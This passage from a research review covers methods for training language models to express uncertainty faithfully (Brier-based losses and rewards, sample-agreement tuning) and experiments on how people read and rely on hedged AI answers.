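### Three training targets

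The simplest training target is a hedged style, which a model learns from cautious answers written by people or another model. It learns to hedge wherever those examples contain hedges. If they include hedges on the dates of minor treaties, the model will hedge such dates too, including any it knows well. The reasoning models that Gani and colleagues tested had picked up DeepSeek-R1's hesitant style in much this way, and their internal confidence had not fallen.

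The developer can also mark the model's answers as right or wrong and train the model to state the probability that each is right. Finally, the developer can sample several answers to the same question and train the model to state how much they agree, which doesn't require marking them.

Suppose again that answers with a sample agreement of 0.6 are right 40% of the time and unanimous answers are right 80% of the time. If the training works, the targets lead to different hedges.

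| Training target | What the hedge depends on | Minor treaty (A in 6 of 10 runs) | Famous treaty (D in 10 of 10 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged style | Where the examples contained hedges | "Probably", if the examples hedged treaty dates | "Probably", for the same reason |
| Correctness | Anything that predicts a right answer | 40% | 80% |
| Sample agreement | Anything that predicts agreement | 60% | 100% |

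Sample agreement is a faithful training target only for the model that produced the samples. If a developer trained one model on another's hedged answers, it would learn to report the other model's confidence instead of its own.

### From GPT-3 to long answers

Early work mostly trained models to match their hedges to how often their answers were correct. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to add a statement such as "high confidence" to its answers. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the target was the model's average accuracy on a group of similar questions. If the model answered 40% of questions about minor treaties correctly, the target would be 40% for every one of them, so the hedge would describe the type of question more than the particular answer.

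Eikema and colleagues summarize two later approaches. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2022) trained a separate "calibrator" to predict whether a chatbot's answer was right, then had the chatbot generate a response whose hedge matched that prediction. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) worked on long answers with many claims. They started from summaries of several sampled responses, whose hedges reflected agreement between the samples, and then used reinforcement learning to align the hedges with correctness. They called the goal linguistic calibration.

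### ConfTuner's tokenized Brier score

A language model that states a percentage is choosing a token, and ordinary supervised training treats every token except the target as equally wrong. If the target is "90", then "80" is no better than "10". Li and colleagues replace this with a loss that depends on the size of the error:

loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

Here qᵢ is the model's probability of stating i%, and y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model is equally likely to state 90% or 50%. If the answer is right, the loss is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.13. If it is wrong, the loss is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53.

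When the answer has a probability p of being right, the average loss is:

average loss = Σ qᵢ × (i/100 − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The choice of percentage affects only the first part, which is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to p. Training therefore needs only one right-or-wrong mark per answer, not a "true" confidence. But a model that cannot distinguish its good answers from its bad ones would minimize the loss by attaching the same hedge to every answer.

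Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. They tested the models on other HotpotQA questions and on four datasets not used in training. The table shows averages across all five datasets.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
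| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

The higher AUROC shows that the models did more than lower their confidence on every answer. But the gains were uneven. Llama's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.70 on school mathematics but only from 0.54 to 0.57 on questions that invite common misconceptions.

Training Llama on percentages also improved the confidence it expressed in words. When Li and colleagues asked it for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, its AUROC was 0.57 before the training and 0.65 after. When they asked it to express uncertainty in its answer, it wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain". GPT-4o rated this wording, and the AUROC of its ratings rose from 0.62 to 0.68 after the training. This suggests that the training improved an estimate that the model uses in several formats, rather than only teaching it to write lower numbers.

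But that estimate doesn't have to come from the state of the model that answered. Li and colleagues also trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers, and its ratings had an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers. Like Hayes and colleagues' text-reading predictor, Llama must have relied on the text and its own knowledge.

### A reward for calibrated confidence

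Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtract a Brier penalty:

reward = y − (q − y)²

It might seem that a model could do well under this rule by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating 0% confidence. The average reward for an answer with a probability p of being right shows why it could not:

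average reward = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The average reward is then p², so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. If A has a 60% chance of being the treaty's year, giving A with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average. Giving A with 100% confidence earns 0.20 on average, and giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns nothing.

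This protection depends on the penalty being bounded. With a logarithmic penalty, the honest answer would earn 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or about −0.07, so the deliberately wrong answer would score higher. *LoVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does use a logarithmic reward, to penalize confident errors heavily. It works with longer texts, where the model rates each sentence from 0 to 10, and adds separate rewards for qualities such as informativeness to protect the text itself.

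Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA and tested it on that dataset and six others. For comparison, they trained a separate classifier of the same size to judge the answers of a model trained in the ordinary way.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
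| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence must have been near 100% for almost every answer, because the ECE of 0.37 equals the error rate and the AUROC is at chance. The calibration reward corrected this overconfidence but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

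Much of the improvement came from lower confidence in general. The Brier score on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that stated 62% on every question would have scored 0.24. The remaining gain may come partly from the test's design. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so a model could lower its confidence whenever it detected that evidence was missing.

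On the other tasks, the model still ranked its answers about as well, with an almost unchanged AUROC, but its percentages no longer matched its accuracy, and the ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. The separate classifier's ranking got worse on new tasks, which is consistent with Damani and colleagues' suggestion that a model benefits from using the same internal representations to answer and to judge. However, a probe trained on the ordinary model's last layer did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.53.

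This information was also available without training. On HotpotQA, the average probability that the ordinary model gave the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any method. This average was badly overconfident, but an outside editor could have corrected that using the model's past accuracy. On the other tasks, its AUROC was only 0.60.

### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Eikema and colleagues use sample agreement as the target in a method they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT). For each question, they take these steps:

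- Sample ten answers from the model.
- Compare each answer with the other nine and record the share that do not contradict it.
- Convert the share into one of nine hedges, from "impossible" to "certain", based on surveys of how people interpret them.
- Add the hedge to the answer, either by having a second model work it into the sentence or by appending a short sentence such as "It is likely."
- Train the original model on the results.

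In the treaty example, A agrees with five of the other nine answers, B with two and C with none.

| Original answers | Agreement with the other nine | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| A, six times | 0.56 | "It is likely that the year was A," six times |
| B, three times | 0.22 | "It is unlikely that the year was B," three times |
| C, once | 0 | "It is impossible that the year was C," once |

Training on these examples should not change which years the model gives, because they contain A, B and C in the original proportions. Eikema and colleagues prove the general case. Let Y be a random answer from the model, f(Y) the same answer with its hedge added, and n a function that extracts the content and ignores any hedge. If the edit never changes the content, then n(f(Y)) = n(Y) for every answer, and so:

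P(n(f(Y)) = A) = P(n(Y) = A) = 0.6

The proof applies to the edited examples, which a model trained on them only approximates. The second model may also alter an answer's content when it adds a hedge. Eikema and colleagues balanced the training data across ten levels of confidence. If that gave rare answers more weight than they had in the original samples, the proportions of answers in the training data would no longer exactly match the model's own.

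To measure how much training changed the model's answers, they sampled 20 answers per question from the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 before and after training. They compared the two sets by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For example, a change from 60%, 30% and 10% to 50%, 30% and 20% is a distance of 0.1. The distance was little more than that between two sets of samples from the model before training. Appending hedges changed the answers less than adding a request for uncertainty to the prompt did. They could have missed a small shift, because their automatic grouping of answers agreed only moderately with manual grouping in a check on ten questions.

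On three sets of factual questions, the model trained with FUT was 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the original model given a prompt that did not mention uncertainty. The original model was more accurate when Eikema and colleagues asked it to hedge, and the FUT model scored 1.8 to 6.9 points below it with that prompt. They counted an answer as right if the correct name appeared anywhere in it, which may favor longer replies that mention several names.

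The table shows cMFG on PopQA, which was also the source of the training questions.

| Method | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Untrained, asked to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| FUT, hedge appended | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| FUT, hedge worked into the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Only the two OLMo models with hedges inside the sentence score above 0.75, which a model can reach by putting "possibly" in every answer. The scores alone are therefore only modest evidence that the hedges are in the right places. The result doesn't depend on the particular phrases, since the larger OLMo model scored 0.80 with a different set of nine hedges. A version that predicted a number instead of writing a hedge scored 0.81.

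Over half of that model's PopQA answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in a reply that it is almost impossible that a certain person directed a film. This scores well because few samples named that person, but a reader may take it as evidence against the person when the model has only made a weak guess. "My best guess is" would convey the same doubt without implying that the model had ruled the answer out.

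### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* also uses sample agreement, but splits the task into two stages. First, the model learns to write a number from 0 to 1 after each sentence. Then another model turns the numbers into hedges.

In the first stage, the program samples 32 responses to each question, scores them, and makes the better ones more probable. The main reward compares the stated confidence cᵢ in each of a response's n sentences with the measured agreement gᵢ:

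faithfulness reward = (1 / n) × Σ (1 − (cᵢ − gᵢ)²)

If agreement on the minor treaty's year is 0.6, stating a confidence of 0.65 earns a reward of 0.998, and stating 0.95 earns 0.878. This reward has a weight of 12. Smaller rewards cover correct answers, calibration and the required format.

The "metacognitive" part concerns how well the model judges its own performance. The program asks the model how sure it is that its stated confidence matches its true internal confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. It compares the reply, F_pred, with F_gold, the share of sentences in which stated confidence was within 0.10 of the measured agreement:

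Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)²

When a response is more faithful than average, the program multiplies its advantage in faithfulness over the other responses by 1 + Z. Suppose two responses both state 0.6 for A, so F_gold is 1 for each. If the model's self-assessment is 0.9 for one and 0.2 for the other, the multipliers are 1.99 and 1.36. Training reinforces the first response more strongly, although both state their confidence equally faithfully. Responses with below-average faithfulness get no multiplier, so training doesn't reward a model for giving an unfaithful response and correctly predicting that it is unfaithful.

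The researchers trained four models on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested them on ten tasks, including mathematics, science exams and reading comprehension. The table gives average cMFG* for the two largest models.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| FUT | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Same rewards without the self-assessment multiplier | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With the multiplier | 0.84 | 0.83 |
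| With the multiplier, then rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Some of Qwen's gain may reflect problems with the scores it is measured against. Before training, Qwen scored 0.07 on one science test and averaged 0.59 on the other nine, so the 0.07 may be a scoring problem. Training without the multiplier often produced gibberish after an unclosed formatting tag, so part of the multiplier's benefit may be tidier output rather than better self-knowledge.

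FUT aims to preserve the model's answers, but this training does not. Llama's accuracy rose from 31% to 41%, so its hedges describe the confidence of a changed model. A model can earn the faithfulness reward by stating 0.6 when agreement among its answers is 0.6, but it can also take a shortcut by giving the same answer every time and stating 1. The reward for correct answers is one safeguard, and removing it in a preliminary test on PopQA reduced accuracy from 39% to 27%.

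### Turning the numbers into hedges

In the second stage, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, edits the finished response. It receives the response, a description of the desired style, and, for each sentence, up to 20 hedges that people associate with roughly the stated level of confidence. These hedges are the only information it receives about each sentence's confidence level.

Average cMFG* fell only from 0.84 to 0.82 for Llama and stayed at 0.83 for Qwen. This is strong evidence that a hedge added after generation can match the model's confidence, provided the editor receives a good signal. The timing of the hedge mattered much less than the information it was based on. Before training, the same models scored only 0.60 and 0.54, even though they wrote their own hedges and the prompt told them to hedge when uncertain.

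The test has the same weakness as RALC's, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also rated how decisive the rewritten answers sounded. But the scores were similar when other models did the rewriting (0.79 and 0.84 for GPT-5 Mini, 0.82 and 0.83 for Qwen3 8B). Equal averages also don't guarantee that each sentence kept its level of confidence, although RALC's edits closely followed the order of the signal it received.

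Separating the stages also lets a developer change the style or vocabulary of the hedges without retraining the model. The choice of words still matters, though, because limiting the editor to five hedges per level reduced Llama's score to 0.77.

### Internal state or surface cues

A trained model could score well just by learning which questions tend to produce inconsistent answers, such as those about the directors of obscure films. Ghosh and colleagues found that the words in a question partly predict whether its answers will be inconsistent.

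One test is whether the training transfers to other subjects, since cues about obscure films are of little use in mathematics. FUT transferred well from PopQA to two other sets of trivia questions, where the larger OLMo model scored 0.76 and 0.77, but these are similar tasks. In a harder test, from the metacognitive feedback paper, Llama and Qwen averaged 0.80 and 0.81 across the ten tasks even when the main training used only mathematics problems. However, both models had first learned the output format from 200 examples of each task, including measured confidence, so no task was entirely new to them. Without that step in the PopQA experiment, Llama still scored about 0.8 on most tasks, but Qwen's average fell from 0.83 to about 0.69.

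Answers with low agreement are another useful test, because a model that simply sounds confident will fail on them. The table shows the faithfulness of a Llama model trained on PopQA without the self-assessment multiplier.

| Sample agreement | PopQA | Science exams (SciQ) | Mixed exams (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 0.9–1 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

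If a model stated the same confidence in every answer, its gaps in the top and bottom rows would add up to at least 0.8, because agreement in those rows differs by at least that much. The two faithfulness scores would then add up to at most 1.2. The actual totals are between 1.57 and 1.62, so stated confidence did vary with agreement on all three tasks. But it was still too high for the answers with the least agreement, especially on the two tasks other than PopQA. On MMLU, Llama's stated confidence was roughly 0.4 too high for answers that it almost never repeated. The paper reports that with the multiplier, faithfulness on PopQA is similar at every level of agreement.

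Neither test rules out cues in the question, because hard questions exist in every subject and tend to have low agreement. Comparing different answers to the same question would rule them out. In an example from Eikema and colleagues, the trained OLMo model gave several answers when asked who directed *Anything Else*. It called Woody Allen "certain" or "very likely" and a nonsensical name "almost impossible". The question was the same each time, so its wording cannot explain the difference.

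In those answers the hedge came before the name, so it could not have drawn on the confidence a model stores after finishing an answer. The model may have based the hedge on the name it was about to give, or it may have generated the hedge first and then a name to fit, since a model that has written "It is almost impossible that" will tend to continue with an unlikely name. The hedge would match the answer in either case. Hedges placed after the answer avoid this ambiguity, although they scored lower. Eikema and colleagues suggest that hedges inside the sentence are easier to learn because they read more naturally.

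The most direct test would be to repeat Kumaran and colleagues' experiments on a trained model, changing its internal state after the answer without changing the question or answer. If the appended hedge then changed from "It is likely" to "It is unlikely", the hedge would depend on more than the visible text.

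## How people read and act on hedged answers

Even a hedge that matches a model's confidence is useful only if readers understand it and act on it. As a group, people agree fairly well on which hedges sound more certain, but individuals can take the same phrase to mean very different probabilities. Hedges tend to make people trust an answer less, but whether they help people tell right answers from wrong ones depends mostly on which answers are hedged.

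### What readers take a hedge to mean

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people read statements containing one of 14 expressions of uncertainty and gave a probability for each. They could not check the statements, so they had to judge the phrase rather than rely on what they knew. As a group, they gave higher probabilities to more confident phrases.

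Despite this agreement about order, individuals can interpret the same word very differently. If an editor uses "possible" to mean 50%, some readers will think the claim is probably false and others will think it is nearly certain.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues built a larger set of human ratings for *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They had GPT-5, Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write answers to 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, and sampled 10,000 of the answers. Five crowdworkers scored each one from 0 to 100. To filter the scores, they identified the workers who had followed the instructions most reliably, calculated the mean and standard deviation of those workers' scores at each level, and discarded any score more than one standard deviation from the mean.

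The filter kept only 12,762 of the 50,000 scores, and only 1,622 answers still had the three scores needed for the final dataset. If everyone had read the hedges as the most reliable workers did, the filter should have kept about two thirds of the scores rather than a quarter. Some of the discarded scores were clearly mistakes, such as a 100 for a noncommittal answer. Others may have been honest readings, and the filter could not separate the two. The dataset is therefore a better guide to how people read a hedge on average than to how much they disagree.

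The ratings also show how well language models judge how hedges sound to people. On the 0–100 scale, scores from Yona and colleagues' method of measuring decisiveness typically differed from the average human rating by about 17 points, even with GPT-5 as the rater. Scores from a small model that Tao and colleagues trained on human ratings differed by about 7, although those ratings had passed through the same filter.

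### When a model uses a phrase differently

Readers can also misinterpret a hedge because a model uses the phrase in an unusual way. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected people's interpretations of 115 phrases from psychology research going back to 1967, averaging 336 ratings per phrase. They then had GPT-4o answer science questions using such phrases, and fitted a value to each phrase based on how well it predicted a correct answer.

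| Phrase | Human reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| sure | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

The values for GPT-4o are hard to take literally, because a zero for "likely" would mean that every answer containing the word was wrong. All the values in the comparison are multiples of 1/31, from exactly 0 to exactly 1, so they look more like rescaled ranks than probabilities. Their order is more informative. GPT-4o's "I think" was a better sign of a right answer than its "very likely", although people read "very likely" as the better sign.

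A reader who takes such hedges at face value can do worse than one who ignores them. Duan and colleagues used the human readings to predict which of GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems were right, and the AUROC was 0.41, slightly worse than guessing. When they used fitted values instead, it was about 0.6. The hedges therefore contained some information that an ordinary reader could not have extracted.

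Models can also choose the wrong phrase even when they have the right number. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models by giving them simulated predictions and asking them to describe each likelihood with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually repeated their choices, but the choices did not reliably follow the size of the numbers. Stating the likelihood directly in the prompt did not solve the problem.

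### Lower trust and better judgment

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, ran one of the first large experiments on how people respond to a language model's hedges. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often, and gave more accurate answers themselves. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, note that impersonal wording, such as "there is uncertainty, but...", was less effective.

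Higher accuracy does not necessarily mean that people got better at spotting errors. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, and the system is right on a share a of them. If hedges reduce agreement by the same amount d on right and wrong answers, then:

change in people's accuracy = d × (1 − a) − d × a = d × (1 − 2a)

If hedges make people 20 points less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 4 points when the system is right 40% of the time and falls by 12 points when it is right 80% of the time. To find out whether hedges improve judgment, researchers need to compare how often people accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones. If judgment improves, the gap between these rates widens, rather than both rates just falling.

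### Hedges on the right moves and the wrong ones

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley made this comparison in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, using a puzzle for two players. One player, the Helper, sees a pattern of four blocks. The other, the Worker, has 24 similar-looking pieces but cannot see the pattern. The Helper describes a piece, and the Worker picks one, places it and reports back. If the Helper cannot see the board, a report that only repeats the instruction can hide a mistake.

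In the recorded games, people had played the Helper and GPT-4.1 had played the Worker. The researchers showed moves from these games to 210 people in the UK, who judged them from the Helper's point of view. For each move, participants rated how likely it was to be right and how confident the Worker sounded. They also chose whether to accept the move, change it, ask about it or give a more specific instruction. About 36% of the moves were right.

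Each participant saw one of five versions. The first had the Worker's original messages, and the second added a precise description of the chosen piece. The third and fourth also added a hedge to some messages. In the third, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the fourth, they put the same hedge on moves where GPT-4.1's uncertainty was high. The fifth had the original messages but showed the board.

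| Version | How confident the Worker sounded (0–100) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Description added | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, hedges only on wrong moves | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
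| Original message, board visible | 83.3 | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

With the original messages, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding a description reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, although the Worker sounded as confident as before. The description gave people something to compare with the instruction, so they could find errors without any hedge.

Hedging only wrong moves helped further. Participants accepted 34% of the hedged moves, compared with 59% of the same moves when they had only the description. They also accepted slightly fewer right moves, none of which was hedged (74% instead of 79%), but that difference could be due to chance. With these hedges, participants judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board. They also accepted fewer of the wrong moves that had no hedge (37% instead of 51%), so seeing some hedges may have made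 them more careful overall.

Poelitz and colleagues placed hedges without using the correct answers. They had GPT-4.1 state a probability for each available piece and added a hedge when the entropy of these probabilities exceeded 1.34 nats. This rule added hedges to 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones.

| Type of move | Accepted with description only | Accepted in the version with hedges |
|---|---|---|
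| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

Acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell, but not significantly (p = 0.22). Acceptance of the hedged right moves fell even more, and participants accepted slightly more of the errors that the rule had missed. Overall, the gap in acceptance between right and wrong moves was 10.0 points, compared with 21.5 with the description alone, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.14). The experiment therefore found no benefit from these hedges. It suggests that they may do harm, but does not establish it.

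The two hedged versions used identical wording, and the Worker sounded about equally unsure in both. But participants were significantly better at telling right moves from wrong ones when the hedges appeared only on errors. The hedges made people doubt a move whether it was right or wrong, so the benefit came from where the hedges were placed.

Using the model's uncertainty to place hedges worked little better than placing them at random. About 64% of the moves in the study were wrong, so hedging 42 moves at random would have flagged about 27 errors, compared with the 29 that the rule flagged. On these moves, GPT-4.1's stated belief in its chosen piece had an AUROC of 0.50, compared with 0.65 across all the recorded moves.

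These hedges did depend on the model's own estimate, so the edit had not separated stated confidence from internal confidence. They failed to help because the estimate did not predict errors. In a separate test, Poelitz and colleagues found one reason a model can be confident when it is wrong. Adding look-alike pieces to the board raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely raised the model's uncertainty. The model often switched to the wrong piece and was almost as sure of it, instead of dividing its belief among the similar ones. A faithful hedge would convey this misplaced confidence to the reader.

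Hedging only the errors is not possible in ordinary use, because anyone who knew which moves were wrong could correct them. It does show how much this wording can achieve with perfect error detection. The benefit may also be larger or smaller in a live game, since participants judged recorded moves and their choices had no consequences.

Overall accuracy would have been a poor way to judge these results, because someone who rejected every move, without distinguishing one from another, would have been right about 64% of the time. The acceptance rates imply that participants were right on roughly 67% of moves with the perfectly placed hedges, only slightly better than rejecting everything, and on roughly 54% with hedges based on the model's uncertainty.

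### What models know and what users think they know

Hedges based on a model's confidence can help when that confidence predicts errors, as Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They compared a model's internal confidence with people's confidence in its answers. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely these two measures match the model's accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

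In experiments, 301 people estimated the chance that a language model's answer was right. They saw the question and the model's answer and explanation, but not its internal confidence. The questions were either multiple-choice, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, or trivia, answered by GPT-4o mini. With ordinary explanations, participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

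The researchers then prompted the models for explanations that opened with language expressing low, medium or high confidence. Based on people's ratings of these explanations, both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence. This is effectively an edit with a confidence signal, because each answer and its confidence were fixed before a second prompt set the tone of the explanation.

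The narrower discrimination gap matters more, because making every answer sound less certain could have reduced the calibration gap without helping readers tell right answers from wrong ones. But Steyvers and colleagues selected questions so that the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. In everyday use, a model may be nearly certain of most of its answers, right or wrong, and matching the wording to its confidence would then give readers less information.

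### Disclaimers, highlighted words and finer detail

Many chatbots always display a warning that they can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a warning with two other interventions in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of items in two jars. They answered first on their own and then with advice from GPT-4o. The researchers made the LSAT advice correct half the time.

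One group saw plain advice. For the others, the researchers added a fixed reminder to verify the information, highlighted words the model had given a low probability, or left out the final answer so that participants had to work it out from the reasoning.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested how finely a system should break down the uncertainty it reports. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw either no uncertainty information, one figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the argument, or a color for each word. They could also follow links or search the web.

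The table shows how often people followed right and wrong advice. The LSAT figures cover only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice, so the two experiments' percentages are not directly comparable.

| Experiment and display | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| LSAT, fixed reminder | 71% | 44% | 27 |
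| LSAT, highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| LSAT, final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Medical, no uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% | 31 |
| Medical, one figure per answer | 77% | 55% | 22 |
| Medical, one figure per step | 82% | 52% | 30 |
| Medical, color for each word | 89% | 57% | 31 |

The fixed reminder produced the largest gap on the LSAT questions, even though it was the same for right and wrong advice. It may have prompted people to reread the argument, and they could then find the error by their own reasoning. This would work less well for a treaty date, which most readers can't check without looking it up.

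The evidence for this benefit is also weak. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. The reminder significantly improved this ratio on the LSAT questions (p = 0.04), but the other 11 comparisons across the LSAT questions and jar estimates were not significant.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 studies, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising. The reviewers also point out that most studies measure whether people relied on an answer, but not whether they doubted it or tried to check it.

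Highlighting mostly reduced trust. On the LSAT questions, people followed less of the wrong advice and less of the right advice, although the second difference could be due to chance. They rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw it without highlights did. Their confidence in their answers rose more after bad decisions about whether to follow the advice than after good ones. One reason may be that the highlights marked improbable words, which can reflect a choice of phrasing instead of doubt about the answer.

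In the medical experiment, coloring each word increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and the increase was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. Participants' accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups and did not differ significantly. More detail about uncertainty therefore led people to trust the AI more without improving their judgment.

By contrast, participants who saw an uncertainty figure for each step clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the display to judge reliability instead of consulting outside sources. Their searches were also better targeted, since they searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. But the system obtained its uncertainty figures differently for each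 display, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of these differences.

Conversation logs offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to label users' replies in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges that contained a claim to check. Uncertain wording tended to accompany both reactions, requests for support slightly more than disputes. This does not show that hedges cause people to check, because difficult questions may produce both hedges and follow-up questions. The logs also do not record whether users checked elsewhere.

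### Whether readers learn what hedges are worth

People who use the same chatbot every day could in principle learn how much its hedges mean. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with numerical confidence scores. In each of 50 trials, the 200 participants watched an animation of colored dots, then saw an AI's judgment of which color had more dots and its confidence score. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so participants could judge whether the AI was "correct" only from its score. They learned the answer after each trial.

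The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence scores were reasonable in only one. In two others they were consistently too high or too low, and in the fourth, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong.

| Confidence scores | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
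| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence almost completely. Reversed confidence was much harder, and 44% of the people who saw it did not learn to use it well, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. This suggests that regular users may be able to compensate for poor calibration, at least when they get quick feedback, but they cannot compensate for poor resolution, because a hedge that appears equally often on right and wrong answers doesn't help them tell which is which.

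None of the four groups received scores of that kind, since an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time in every group. However, the mathematical model that Li and Steyvers fitted to their data gives a prediction. It assumes that people turn the AI's stated confidence c into their own estimate v that it is right:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here b is their general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. After each trial, w changes according to how wrong their estimate was:

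new w = w + α × (g − v) × ln(c / (1 − c))

In this formula, g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is how fast the person learns. Suppose b is 0, w is 1 and α is 0.1. If the AI says it is 90% sure, the person's estimate is also 90%. w then rises by about 0.02 if the AI is right and falls by about 0.20 if it is wrong. If only half of these confident answers are right, w falls by about 0.09 per trial on average. Over time, a person following this rule would stop responding to the AI's confidence.

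Some participants in the reversed group similarly stopped following the confidence scores without learning to use them in reverse. They began by trusting high confidence, as the others did, but their average w was close to zero by the last trial.

Bo and colleagues raise the related concern that disclaimers may cause alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. Their experiment could not test this because each participant saw the reminder with only four pieces of advice. If alarm fatigue also affects verbal hedges, readers might learn to ignore "probably" when a filter adds it to every answer, and continue to ignore it when a model uses it for good reason.

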